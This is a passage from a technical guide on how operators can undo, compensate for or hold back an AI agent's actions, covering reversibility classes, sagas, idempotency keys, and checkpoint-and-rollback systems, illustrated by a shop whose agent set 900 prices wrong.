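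The same setting can make the agent's own damage larger than its log shows. In another of Oracle's examples, deleting one manager's record also deletes the records of the five people below him. An undo must restore all six, starting with the manager's, because the others refer to it. SQLite's session extension records these automatic deletions, but a harness that logs only the agent's command would miss them.

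The undo can also trigger automatic rules. If the shop's database emails customers whenever a product on their wish list changes price, restoring 870 prices could send hundreds of emails. Staff should check for such rules and switch off any that contact people.

### One transaction, with a preview

The undo should run as a single transaction, so that the database saves all of it or none. If the program crashed after restoring an order's items but before recalculating the total, the order would be wrong in a new way. The shop could proceed as follows:

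1. Calculate the undo without changing anything, and list the 870 prices to restore and the 30 to leave.
2. Show the list to someone who knows the products, with all three prices for each of the 30.
3. Start a transaction and run the conditional writes.
4. Recalculate stored totals and check unique values and foreign keys.
5. Compare the result with the approved list. If they match, save the transaction, and otherwise cancel it.

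Staff might change two more prices while the reviewer reads the list. The conditional writes would restore only 868 prices, and the comparison would show the difference. Staff could approve the shorter list or start again.

For its preview, Oracle's Flashback Transaction instead makes the changes and produces a report, but doesn't save them until the administrator confirms. It locks the affected rows so that nobody can create new dependencies. This guarantees that the administrator approves exactly what the database will save, but colleagues can't edit those rows until she finishes reading the report. For a busy shop, calculating the list first is more practical.

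The agent's own tools may be unsuitable for the undo. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested saved each change before it returned, so 870 calls to it would be 870 separate transactions. If the connection failed halfway, the shop would have some restored prices and some wrong ones. An administrator should connect to the database directly instead.

If an undo stops halfway, staff can run it again, provided the program recognises the prices it has already restored. Otherwise it would send hundreds of correct prices for review because they no longer match the agent's values.

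The undo also needs its own session number and log entries, because it can be wrong too. Staff might learn the next day that the supplier really had cut some of the 870 prices. With a log of the undo, they could reverse it for only those products. Oracle keeps similar records, and an administrator who backs out a Flashback Transaction restores the original changes.

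## Dealing with actions that cannot be exactly reversed

The shop's undo can correct 870 prices, but it can't reverse the 12 wrong card charges or unsend the 12 confirmation emails. Staff can only offset these with new actions, which cost money and leave traces of their own. An operator should therefore sort an agent's possible actions before it starts work, so that the harness can allow some, request approval for others and hold back the rest.

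### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for actions that nobody can take back. The examples here come from the shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a price | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved old state | Editing a private draft of the catalogue after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
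| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost and an acceptable result | Ordering from a supplier that charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort | Removing an employee's access to the stock system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without approval |

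Exact restoration, which R1 promises, has three requirements:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever carries out the recovery already has permission to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The shop's price change isn't restorable in this sense. The log holds the old prices and staff have permission to write them back, but customers saw the wrong prices and 12 placed orders.

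Even a small leftover moves an action from R1 to R2. If an agent creates a table with automatic row numbers in SQLite and then deletes it, SQLite keeps an empty internal table it had used for the numbering. Most owners would accept that, but the database isn't exactly as it was.

A tool's class can also depend on how the agent uses it. The scheme assigns each tool the class of its broadest effect, then lowers the class for narrow, clearly harmless uses. It treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. It can class an edit to a private file as R1 if the harness first confirms that a saved copy exists, but a saved copy can't lower a payment or a disclosure to R1.

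Whether reopening a closed browser tab restores unsaved text depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by typing text into test pages, closing the tabs and reopening them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Their registry still gives closing a tab a single label, R3.

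### A draft registry of 536 tools

That registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 of the tools R0, the label for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4.

More than half of the tools that change anything are labeled "irreversible" (R4), but the share of agents' actions that are irreversible may be different. A tool that can run any database command is labeled R4 because of the worst command it could run, and the registry doesn't record how often agents use each tool.

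The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. He approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI proposed them, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy or agreement between independent people. An operator would still care that the sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, but the review put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might see a change.

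Waghmare and Sufi also tested a gate, a program that checks each proposed call and requests approval for R2, R3 and R4. In 1,209 recorded agent runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes, so the classes didn't reduce interruptions. Letting the gate skip approval when the harness had saved a copy of a private file removed only one request.

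The gate did better in runs where an attacker had misled the agent. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 cases the researchers could trace, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. However, all 11 extra cases depended on the gate treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

### Finding the way back before approving the action

A label records somebody's earlier judgement that recovery is possible. *POLAR* describes a gate that instead tries to work out the recovery steps for each proposed action. An expert first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed, and scores each way back between 0 and 1:

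| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | The expert's confidence, *w* |
| The action is reversible under a condition, such as a time limit | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up or has an external side effect | 0 |

Before a call runs, the gate looks up the current state, assembles a sequence of recovery steps and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. Suppose cancelling a hotel booking has a loss of 0.3 and the expert is fully confident in it. The score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so the gate refuses the booking. With this threshold, a compensation passes only if its loss is 0.2 or less.

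The tests used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1, but the two that had scored highest without the gate lost 0.07 and 0.12. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers often want something irreversible, and the agent presumably fails the task when the gate blocks it. These scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

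The recovery sequence is also only a hypothesis, because the gate doesn't run it. The gate checks the state before the action and doesn't simulate the state afterwards. A refund may look available when the agent takes a payment but fail a week later because the customer has closed the account.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by the structure of their effects. An idempotent action, in the paper's sense, changes nothing in the outside world. A reversible action can be exactly undone by another action, as deleting a file undoes creating it. A compensable action can't be exactly undone, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action has no practical remedy.

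This scheme treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because an outsider has received the content. Each classification fits some emails. A second message can repair most of the harm from a wrong total, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. An operator should probably class emails by what they contain, not just by the tool that sends them.

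Zhai and colleagues argue that no planning can avoid the work of compensating for an action once the agent has taken it. They measure a task's flexibility by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. A task with eight tools, two of which send emails or payments, would score 0.75. From this they estimate how many actions will need compensation, but the estimate holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and an agent with ten tools might mostly use the one that sends emails.

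Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, then returns to the point just before it by reversing or offsetting everything the agent did from then on. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, they found that this gave results about as good as restarting the task while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. For mistakes in separate records, the rule reverses too much. If an agent sent 20 emails to suppliers and only the third was wrong, the software would also send corrections for the 17 correct emails that followed.

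### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to speed up databases that had to handle transactions lasting hours or days. A database usually locks the records that a transaction uses until it ends, which keeps everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. Each of these has an offsetting transaction, C1, C2 and so on, except that the last may not need one. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

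- T1, T2, …, Tn if all the steps succeed
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1 if the work stops after step j

If a customer wants five airline seats and the program stops after reserving three, the database runs C3, C2 and C1 to cancel them. Each cancellation subtracts one from the current reservation count instead of writing back the old count, for the same reason as with the shop's stock counts.

Releasing the locks early lets other people see unfinished work. A traveller might find the flight full and book with another airline an hour before the three seats are cancelled, and the cancellation doesn't undo that booking.

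A saga can also recover forwards, by completing the missing steps. If the shop has recorded an order and charged the card correctly but the mail program fails, it makes more sense to send the email later than to cancel the sale.

### Refunds and corrections in the shop

Each of the 12 affected orders is a small saga. To cancel an order for product 4417, which the customer bought for €2.50 instead of €24.99, staff would offset each step:

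| Original step | Offsetting step | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Record the order and take one item from stock | Cancel the order and add one to the stock count | The cancelled order, and any sale lost while the item seemed to be out of stock |
| Charge the card €2.50 | Refund €2.50 | Both entries on the customer's statement, and any card fee that the shop can't recover |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | Both emails, and anything the customer did after reading the first |

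This adds 12 refunds and 12 corrections to the original 12 charges and 12 emails, raising the number of external effects from 24 to 48. The shop's books balance, but 12 customers have lost a purchase they thought was complete.

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would also send the correction email before the refund. If the email says the money is on its way and the refund then fails, the shop will have sent the customer two wrong emails. Staff should issue the refund first and email the customer once the card company has accepted it.

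Instead of cancelling an order, the shop could honour the wrong price and lose €22.49 in revenue on each unit of product 4417, or ask the customer to pay the difference. The best choice depends on the goods, the customer and the law. With 12 orders, a person can decide each case.

### Compensations that fail

A refund can fail because the customer has closed the account, and a cancellation can fail because the supplier has already sent the goods. The list of compensations therefore needs the same care as the list of original actions. For each of the 12 refunds, the list should show whether staff have started it, whether the card company has confirmed it, and who will deal with it if it fails. Otherwise, if the connection drops after the ninth refund, nobody will know which customers are still waiting.

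Missing compensations are harder to notice than failed ones. The software in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* logs each tool call as pending before it runs, then as completed or failed. To recover, it looks up the compensation for each call and fills in the details from the call's inputs and results. If it finds no compensation, it assumes the tool has no side effects. If a developer forgot to register a compensation for the email tool, the recovery would skip all 12 emails and appear complete. It is safer to assume, as Waghmare and Sufi's scheme does, that an unknown tool is irreversible, and to pass its calls to a person.

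### Calls with an unknown result

Suppose the shop requests a refund and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The card company may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have made the refund before its reply was lost. The harness can't tell these cases apart. If it tries again, the customer may get two refunds, and if it assumes success, the customer may get none.

An idempotency key makes it safe to try again, provided the other service supports such keys:

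1. The harness creates a unique key for the refund and saves it with the exact request.
2. It sends the key and the request to the card company.
3. The company makes the refund and stores the result under the key.
4. If the harness sends the same key again, the company returns the stored result and makes no second refund.

An idempotency key may not stop an agent from issuing the same refund twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a model writes its request afresh when it retries, so the wording may differ. If the harness computes the key from the text, "refund order 1042" and "refund €2.50 for order 1042" get different keys, and the card company treats them as two refunds. The harness should instead resend the saved request without involving the model, or build the key from facts that don't change, such as the order number and the reason for the refund. The same problem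 arises when an operator restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint and it repeats a payment.

The key mustn't be too general either. If it contained only the customer's number, it would block a legitimate refund for another order.

If a service doesn't support keys, staff have to reconcile the records by comparing the shop's list of actions with the other company's. If the card company's list shows a refund for order 1042, staff mark the refund as complete. If the card company confirms that it has no such refund and isn't processing one, staff can try again.

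Emails are harder to reconcile, because a mail server's log may show that the server accepted a message but not whether the customer received it. The shop could send the correction again, since receiving it twice would do less harm than a duplicate refund.

### Compensation in agent systems: SagaLLM and Planarian

Few agent systems can reverse anything. *Always-On Agents* counted a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

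*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to several agents working together. It pairs each operation with a compensating one and records the data the agents work on, the operations and the reasons for them, and the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system follows the dependencies to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that relied on it. Unlike the rule that reverses everything after the earliest conflict, this can leave unrelated work alone.

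SagaLLM also uses separate agents for checking, each of which sees only a small part of the task, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own mistakes. They report that SagaLLM was more consistent than standalone models when plans had to change, for example in planning a wedding. Those tests focused more on plans than payments, so they give little evidence of how often a real refund or cancellation would succeed. Like the original sagas, SagaLLM lets other programs see unfinished work.

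*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with snapshots. It saves the agent's own files and running programs directly. For a remote database, it uses a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests from the harness to the database. For each command that changes data, the proxy saves the old rows, passes on the command and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, Planarian undoes the database changes in reverse order, then restores the files and programs to match.

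The proxy rejects any request that it cannot compensate for, so it would block the shop's emails. That avoids the silent gap in RAC but rules out a lot of useful work. The prototype can compensate only for database commands.

In 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time. The database requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were a small part of each task. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. That assumption does not hold for the shop, where staff and customers use the same database. Restoring the old rows would erase the garden sale along with the agent's prices.

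### Holding effects back: Atomix and Cordon

The harness can let the agent prepare an external action, such as an email, but release it only after a check. A mistake caught before the email is sent doesn't require a follow-up correction.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat an agent's actions differently according to whether they can be undone. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the traveller a confirmation:

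1. Atomix makes the three reservations at once, because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email and informs the agent that the message is in a queue.
2. When the agent's calls have finished, Atomix closes the list of actions and accepts no more.
3. It waits until no earlier task can still change the same bookings.
4. If everything has succeeded, it sends the email. If the flight has failed, it deletes the email and cancels the reservations.

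To test the holding step, the researchers ran 500 trials in which a task failed or became invalid, so that its message shouldn't have gone out:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method still delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid tasks. Sagas did poorly because compensation begins only after the message has gone. The last row matters more in practice because Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly, and the review of the 536-tool registry shows how easily such judgements differ.

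Atomix had a smaller advantage when recovering from ordinary faults. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail during simulated retail tasks, a rate chosen to stress the methods. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, and restoring a checkpoint completed 16. The other methods completed at most 7%. Atomix helped most when a call had taken effect but its reply was lost.

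Holding effects back can't guarantee that several irreversible actions succeed together. If a task ends with two emails, Atomix sends them one after the other, so the first has already gone out if the second keeps failing. It then stops and gives the operator a record of what it sent and what failed. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only the receiving services could remove this limit, by agreeing in advance to carry out all the actions or none.

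*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. It makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent used to produce each message. This can reveal problems that no single call shows. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise it and send the summary to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the message may disclose the password.

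In 45 test workflows designed to be risky, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon can stop only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. If it crashes while sending a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for somebody to investigate.

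### The price of waiting

When a person approved every risky action, tasks took an average of 31.35 seconds with Cordon, 22.7% longer than the 25.55 seconds they took with no protection. Waiting for approval accounted for the whole increase, at roughly 12 seconds a task. Without that wait, tasks took about a quarter less time than with no protection, partly because the agent made fewer model calls. The wait could be much longer in a real company, where the person who has to approve an action may be in a meeting for an hour.

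Delayed sending avoids the need for approval but protects only against errors that somebody notices before the delay ends. With a ten-minute delay, the shop's staff could have stopped only the last two of the 12 wrong confirmations. Stopping all 12 would have required a one-hour delay, and the 48 customers whose orders were correct would have waited just as long. Some of them might have thought their orders had failed and ordered again.

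A shop can often delay a card payment too, by reserving the money when the customer orders and collecting it when the goods ship. If staff find the error before then, they can release the reservation and have nothing to refund.

Some actions can't wait because the agent needs their results to continue. It can't put a flight number in a traveller's calendar until the airline has confirmed the seat, which is one reason to make reservations immediately and cancel them if necessary. A held message can also go out of date. An email that offers the last item in stock may be wrong an hour later, so the harness should check the facts again just before sending it.

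The best time for the shop to wait would have been before the price change. The agent could have written the 900 prices to a staging table, which holds proposed changes that customers can't see. A simple program could then have compared them with the current prices and flagged any that fell by more than half. It would have flagged all 900, which had fallen by 90%, before the first wrong order, and staff could have discarded the table without refunding anybody. The check would miss a price that was 5% too low. It would also delay correct changes, so if a supplier had just raised its prices, the shop might sell at a loss until somebody approved the shop's new prices.

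## Restarting the agent after a rollback

By 15:20 the shop's staff have restored 870 prices, but the agent still hasn't finished updating the catalogue with the supplier's new prices. If they let it continue, its context will still show it setting 900 prices, most of which are no longer in the database. The agent may also have saved a note for later sessions that the update is complete. Before it takes another step, somebody has to update its context and notes to match the repaired data.

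### Four combinations

An operator can restore the data or keep them, and can return the agent's context to an earlier point or keep it. In the shop, the four combinations would have these results:

| Prices | Agent's context | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The wrong prices remain, and the agent must repair them itself if somebody points them out |
| Restored | Kept | The agent's context shows the update as done, so it may report success or build on prices that no longer exist |
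| Kept | Restored | The agent finds wrong prices with no record of having written them, and may change them again |
| Restored | Restored | The two agree, but the agent has no record of its mistake and may repeat it |

The third combination can make the damage worse, because an agent that divides by ten a second time would cut product 4417 from €2.50 to €0.25. The fourth combination is the best starting point, as long as the operator adds a short note about what went wrong.

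Selective undo complicates the restart because it doesn't return the data to any earlier moment. A context saved at 13:59 matches the database as it was then, but the repaired database also contains later orders and a colleague's 10% discount on 12 garden products. If the agent relied on the prices in its old context, it might overwrite the discount. It should read each value again before changing it, or start a new session with only the task and the note.

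### Deciding when to go back, and how far

Two research systems from 2026 let an agent return to an earlier point in its work and try again. The system in *AgentRewind*, published in August, saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) describes Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which saves the context and the state of the agent's environment before each action.

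In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back. If it concludes that it can't make further progress, it reads a list of its checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened afterward, and chooses one. The agent therefore needs some sign that it has failed. In the tests, an automatic check rejected incomplete work, but the shop's agent had no such check on its prices.

An agent using RIR can request a rollback, but a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether to go back. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent has missed a problem. Whenever it lets the agent continue, it rates how urgent the next review is on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, that review comes after 8 − 4*u* steps, where *u* is the rating, so the gap ranges from eight steps if all looks well to four if the run looks doubtful.

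To find the restore point, RIR first prompts the model to identify the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. The model then compares short summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch and picks the latest checkpoint where the cause is absent. Restoring it removes the cause while keeping as much good work as possible.

The right checkpoint may be well before the visible damage. Suppose the shop's agent misread the supplier's file at 13:50 and wrote the prices at 14:00. Returning its context to 13:59 would leave the misreading in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and found that the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

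### What the agent should remember

AgentRewind adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the restored context, including ideas that proved wrong and alternatives to try. RIR divides what it keeps into four parts:

- the goal of the task
- facts about how the agent's surroundings work
- milestones that earlier attempts reached
- the reason the last attempt failed, and the conditions at the time

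RIR leaves out any claim about the current state, because the rollback may have made it false. In the shop example, it should keep "the supplier's prices need no conversion" and leave out "product 4417 costs €2.50".

Planarian, the system that combines snapshots with compensation, instead keeps the agent's whole context. After a rollback, it adds a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point. Guo and colleagues argue that the old history can mislead the agent if left uncorrected, but that deleting it would remove evidence of what failed.

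In tests of this approach on three computer games, an agent that could go back scored 15 times as high in Mario as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. The tests didn't compare the notice with trimming the context, so they don't show which is better.

### Benchmark results

The researchers behind *AgentRewind* built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed. Using OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, they removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, and the results cover all four combinations:

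| Files | Context | Note on the failed attempt | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | No | 62.2% |
| Restored | Kept | Yes | 65.9% |
| Kept | Restored | Yes | 43.9% |
| Restored | Restored | No | 51.2% |
| Restored | Restored | Yes | 87.8% |

Restoring only the agent's context was worse than not rolling back at all. Restoring both the context and the files without a note was also worse, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes. With only the files restored, the agent completed three more tasks than it did without a rollback. That difference could be chance, since about a quarter of the tasks in the main comparison did not end the same way in all three identical runs.

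One task shows why the restore point matters. The researchers had an agent running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files without altering them, including six that were deliberately malformed. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there could create new malformed files but couldn't recover the original contents. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its library repairs each time, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

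The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of them, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for starting over with notes from earlier attempts.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. These are the average success rates:

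| Model | No recovery | Notes only (Reflexion) | Earlier rollback method (GA-Rollback) | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

RIR had the best average with every model, although Reflexion beat it on the tool-use questions with Qwen3.8-27B. GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, so being able to go back doesn't help by itself. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task and RIR about once.

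Yu and colleagues also tested the two parts of RIR, notes and rollback, separately on the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3. The success rate was 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The full method needed almost ten extra model calls per task to review the run and choose restore points.

Both sets of experiments measure how often an agent finishes a task in an environment that the researchers can reset, with no customers or colleagues changing the same data. If the shop's agent rewound the whole database to 13:59 and then set every price correctly, it would pass such a test even though the rewind had erased an hour of orders. The results are therefore evidence about how to restart an agent, but they don't show how to repair live business data.

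### Fast checkpoints of files and running programs

Frequent rollbacks are practical only if checkpoints are quick. Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. Restoring only the files can leave a running program with file contents from before the rollback in its memory, while restoring only the program leaves its memory referring to files that have since changed.

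Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, save both together, and store only what has changed since the last checkpoint:

1. When the agent finishes an action and is waiting for the model's reply, DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top for later changes.
2. It makes a frozen copy of the agent's running process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it.
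3. It writes a second copy of the process to disk in the background, in case the frozen one is no longer available.
4. To go back, it switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

Dong and colleagues compared this with two existing sandboxes, CubeSandbox and E2B, and with copying the files and rerunning the agent's commands. The average times on coding tasks were:

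| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms, or 9.3 ms from the disk copy |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copy files and rerun commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoints don't delay the agent, because they take less time than the model takes to reply. Storage grows slowly, since an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. When the agent edits a large file, DeltaBox copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that change.

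Memory is the tighter limit. If DeltaBox kept every frozen copy, memory use would grow 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. To reduce this, it can cap the number of copies, delete those the agent will never return to, or make no copy for actions that only read files.

DeltaBox restores the process exactly as it was, so the agent's memory contains no record of the rollback. The harness has to add a note about the failed attempt.

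*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of checkpoints by saving less often. After each turn, it uses the operating system to check what has changed, then saves the files, the running programs, both or neither. The name of the tool the agent called isn't enough to determine what changed, because most of the calls in one set of recorded runs were shell commands, which can do almost anything. When Claude Code worked on Terminal-Bench tasks, 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. The median checkpoint took 0.1 seconds and the slowest 1% took at least a second, but most of that time passed while the agent was waiting for the model.

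Wu and colleagues then crashed each task once at a random point:

| What the system restored | Correct recoveries on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 8–13% |
| Conversation and files | 28–42% |
| Everything Crab had saved | 100% |

On code-repair tasks, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every case, because only the final code counted. Even with a crash and a recovery, tasks using Crab took at most 1.9% longer than undisturbed ones. A crash is easier to recover from than a mistake, though, because the latest checkpoint is usually the right one to restore.

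Crab can restore an agent process to a state older than its files. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the agent writes "a" to a file and then adds "b". If Crab restored the process to its state before the second step, the agent would add "b" again and the file would contain "abb". Crab avoids this by keeping the model's earlier replies. Until the restored agent catches up with its files, Crab answers its repeated requests with those replies and does not carry out the actions again.

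Neither system reverses anything outside the sandbox, such as changes to a remote database.

### When a restored agent pays twice

Suppose the shop lets an agent issue the 12 refunds, and after the ninth, staff restore the agent to a checkpoint from before the first. Its context now shows no refunds, so it starts again from the beginning. An idempotency key would stop the duplicates only if the agent sent the same key for each refund as before, and a restored agent may generate new ones.

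*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested restoring an agent to a point just before a bank transfer it had already made. The simulated bank recognised repeated transfers by their reference numbers. In all ten trials, the restored agent created a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as new and sent the money twice. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Choosing a model's most predictable setting doesn't solve the problem, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

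Restoring an agent also brings back a manager's one-time approval that the agent has already used, if the approval is stored in the agent's context. The service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones so it can reject them. In the experiment, a service with such a list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval, while one without a list accepted both attempts.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools that keeps a log of irreversible effects. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

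- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't repeat the action.
- If it differs in substance, such as in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the work.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence informs the agent before the call goes out.

In the shop, the agent would get the recorded results for the first nine refunds and issue only the last three. The log must stay outside the checkpoint, or a restore would erase the entries the agent needs.

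Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misclassify one. It might block a customer's second, legitimate refund of the same amount. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out rules for how software should save and resume its work, and describes a similar remedy.

The log also needs to include any compensating actions. If the agent ordered the wrong goods and staff cancelled the order, a log without the cancellation would show the order as placed. If the restored agent then had a valid reason to order the same goods, it might get the old confirmation back, and nothing would arrive.

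### Replit's rollback

Replit is a service for building and hosting apps with an AI agent. When a user rolls back to a checkpoint, Replit restores the agent's memory together with the app's files and the development database, which is used for building and testing. The rollback does not change the production database, which holds the data of the app's real users.

Rolling back the code leaves the production database unchanged, so orders that customers placed in the meantime survive. But the restored code may not be compatible with the production data. For example, if the agent splits customers' names into two columns and the user publishes the change, then rolls back the code, the old code would query a single name column that no longer exists in the production database.

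The production database has its own point-in-time recovery, which reaches back seven days by default. To return everything to the same moment, Replit instructs users to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Restoring the database discards all later changes to it, and users can't then move forward to a more recent point.

Users can first view the production database as it stood at a chosen time, without changing anything. For a small error, they could read the old values there and correct only the affected rows.

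The rollback also returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, so the agent may make the same change again unless the user describes the mistake in the next prompt.

### Before the agent continues

The operator should check the following before letting the agent continue:

1. **Cause:** Somebody has found what caused the error and changed the instruction, data or tool responsible.
2. **Context:** The agent has a new session, or a context from before the error began.
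3. **Note:** The context includes what went wrong and what staff have repaired, and tells the agent to read current values from the database.
4. **Saved memories:** Nothing the agent saved for later sessions still describes the reversed work as done.
5. **External effects:** A log outside the checkpoint lists every payment, message and order, along with any refund or cancellation, and the harness checks new calls against it.
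6. **Access:** The agent has new credentials, limited to the task, and no old approvals.
7. **First batch:** The harness is saving before-images again, and a person will approve the first few changes.

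## Testing whether recovery works

### Reports from real use

The broadest evidence on whether recovery works in practice comes from Hapuarachchi, who collected public reports on 50 systems up to 9 November 2026. The 50 comprise 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 runtimes (software that keeps agents running over long periods) and 12 research systems. For each one, Hapuarachchi looked for eight mechanisms that prevent or repair failures, such as resuming from a checkpoint, rolling back the agent's own state and asking a person for approval. Each combination of system and mechanism got a grade:

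| Grade | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None found |
| 1 | The documentation describes the mechanism |
| 2 | An example, test or tutorial demonstrates it |
| 3 | A paper or benchmark measures it |
| 4 | An identifiable user reports using it in a real run |

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all 400 combinations separately and agreed on 298. AI agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade against the sources. No second person repeated that check. Hapuarachchi co-wrote *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, whose software is one of the 12 research systems.

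Among the 38 harnesses and runtimes, 128 combinations reached grade 4. Recovery was full in 19 of them, partial in 54, and unsuccessful in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's own state | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |
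| Compensation | 0 | – |

Of the 27 attempts to resume from a checkpoint, 13 failed and 13 succeeded only partly. Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before a session would resume, and others got the session back without its settings.

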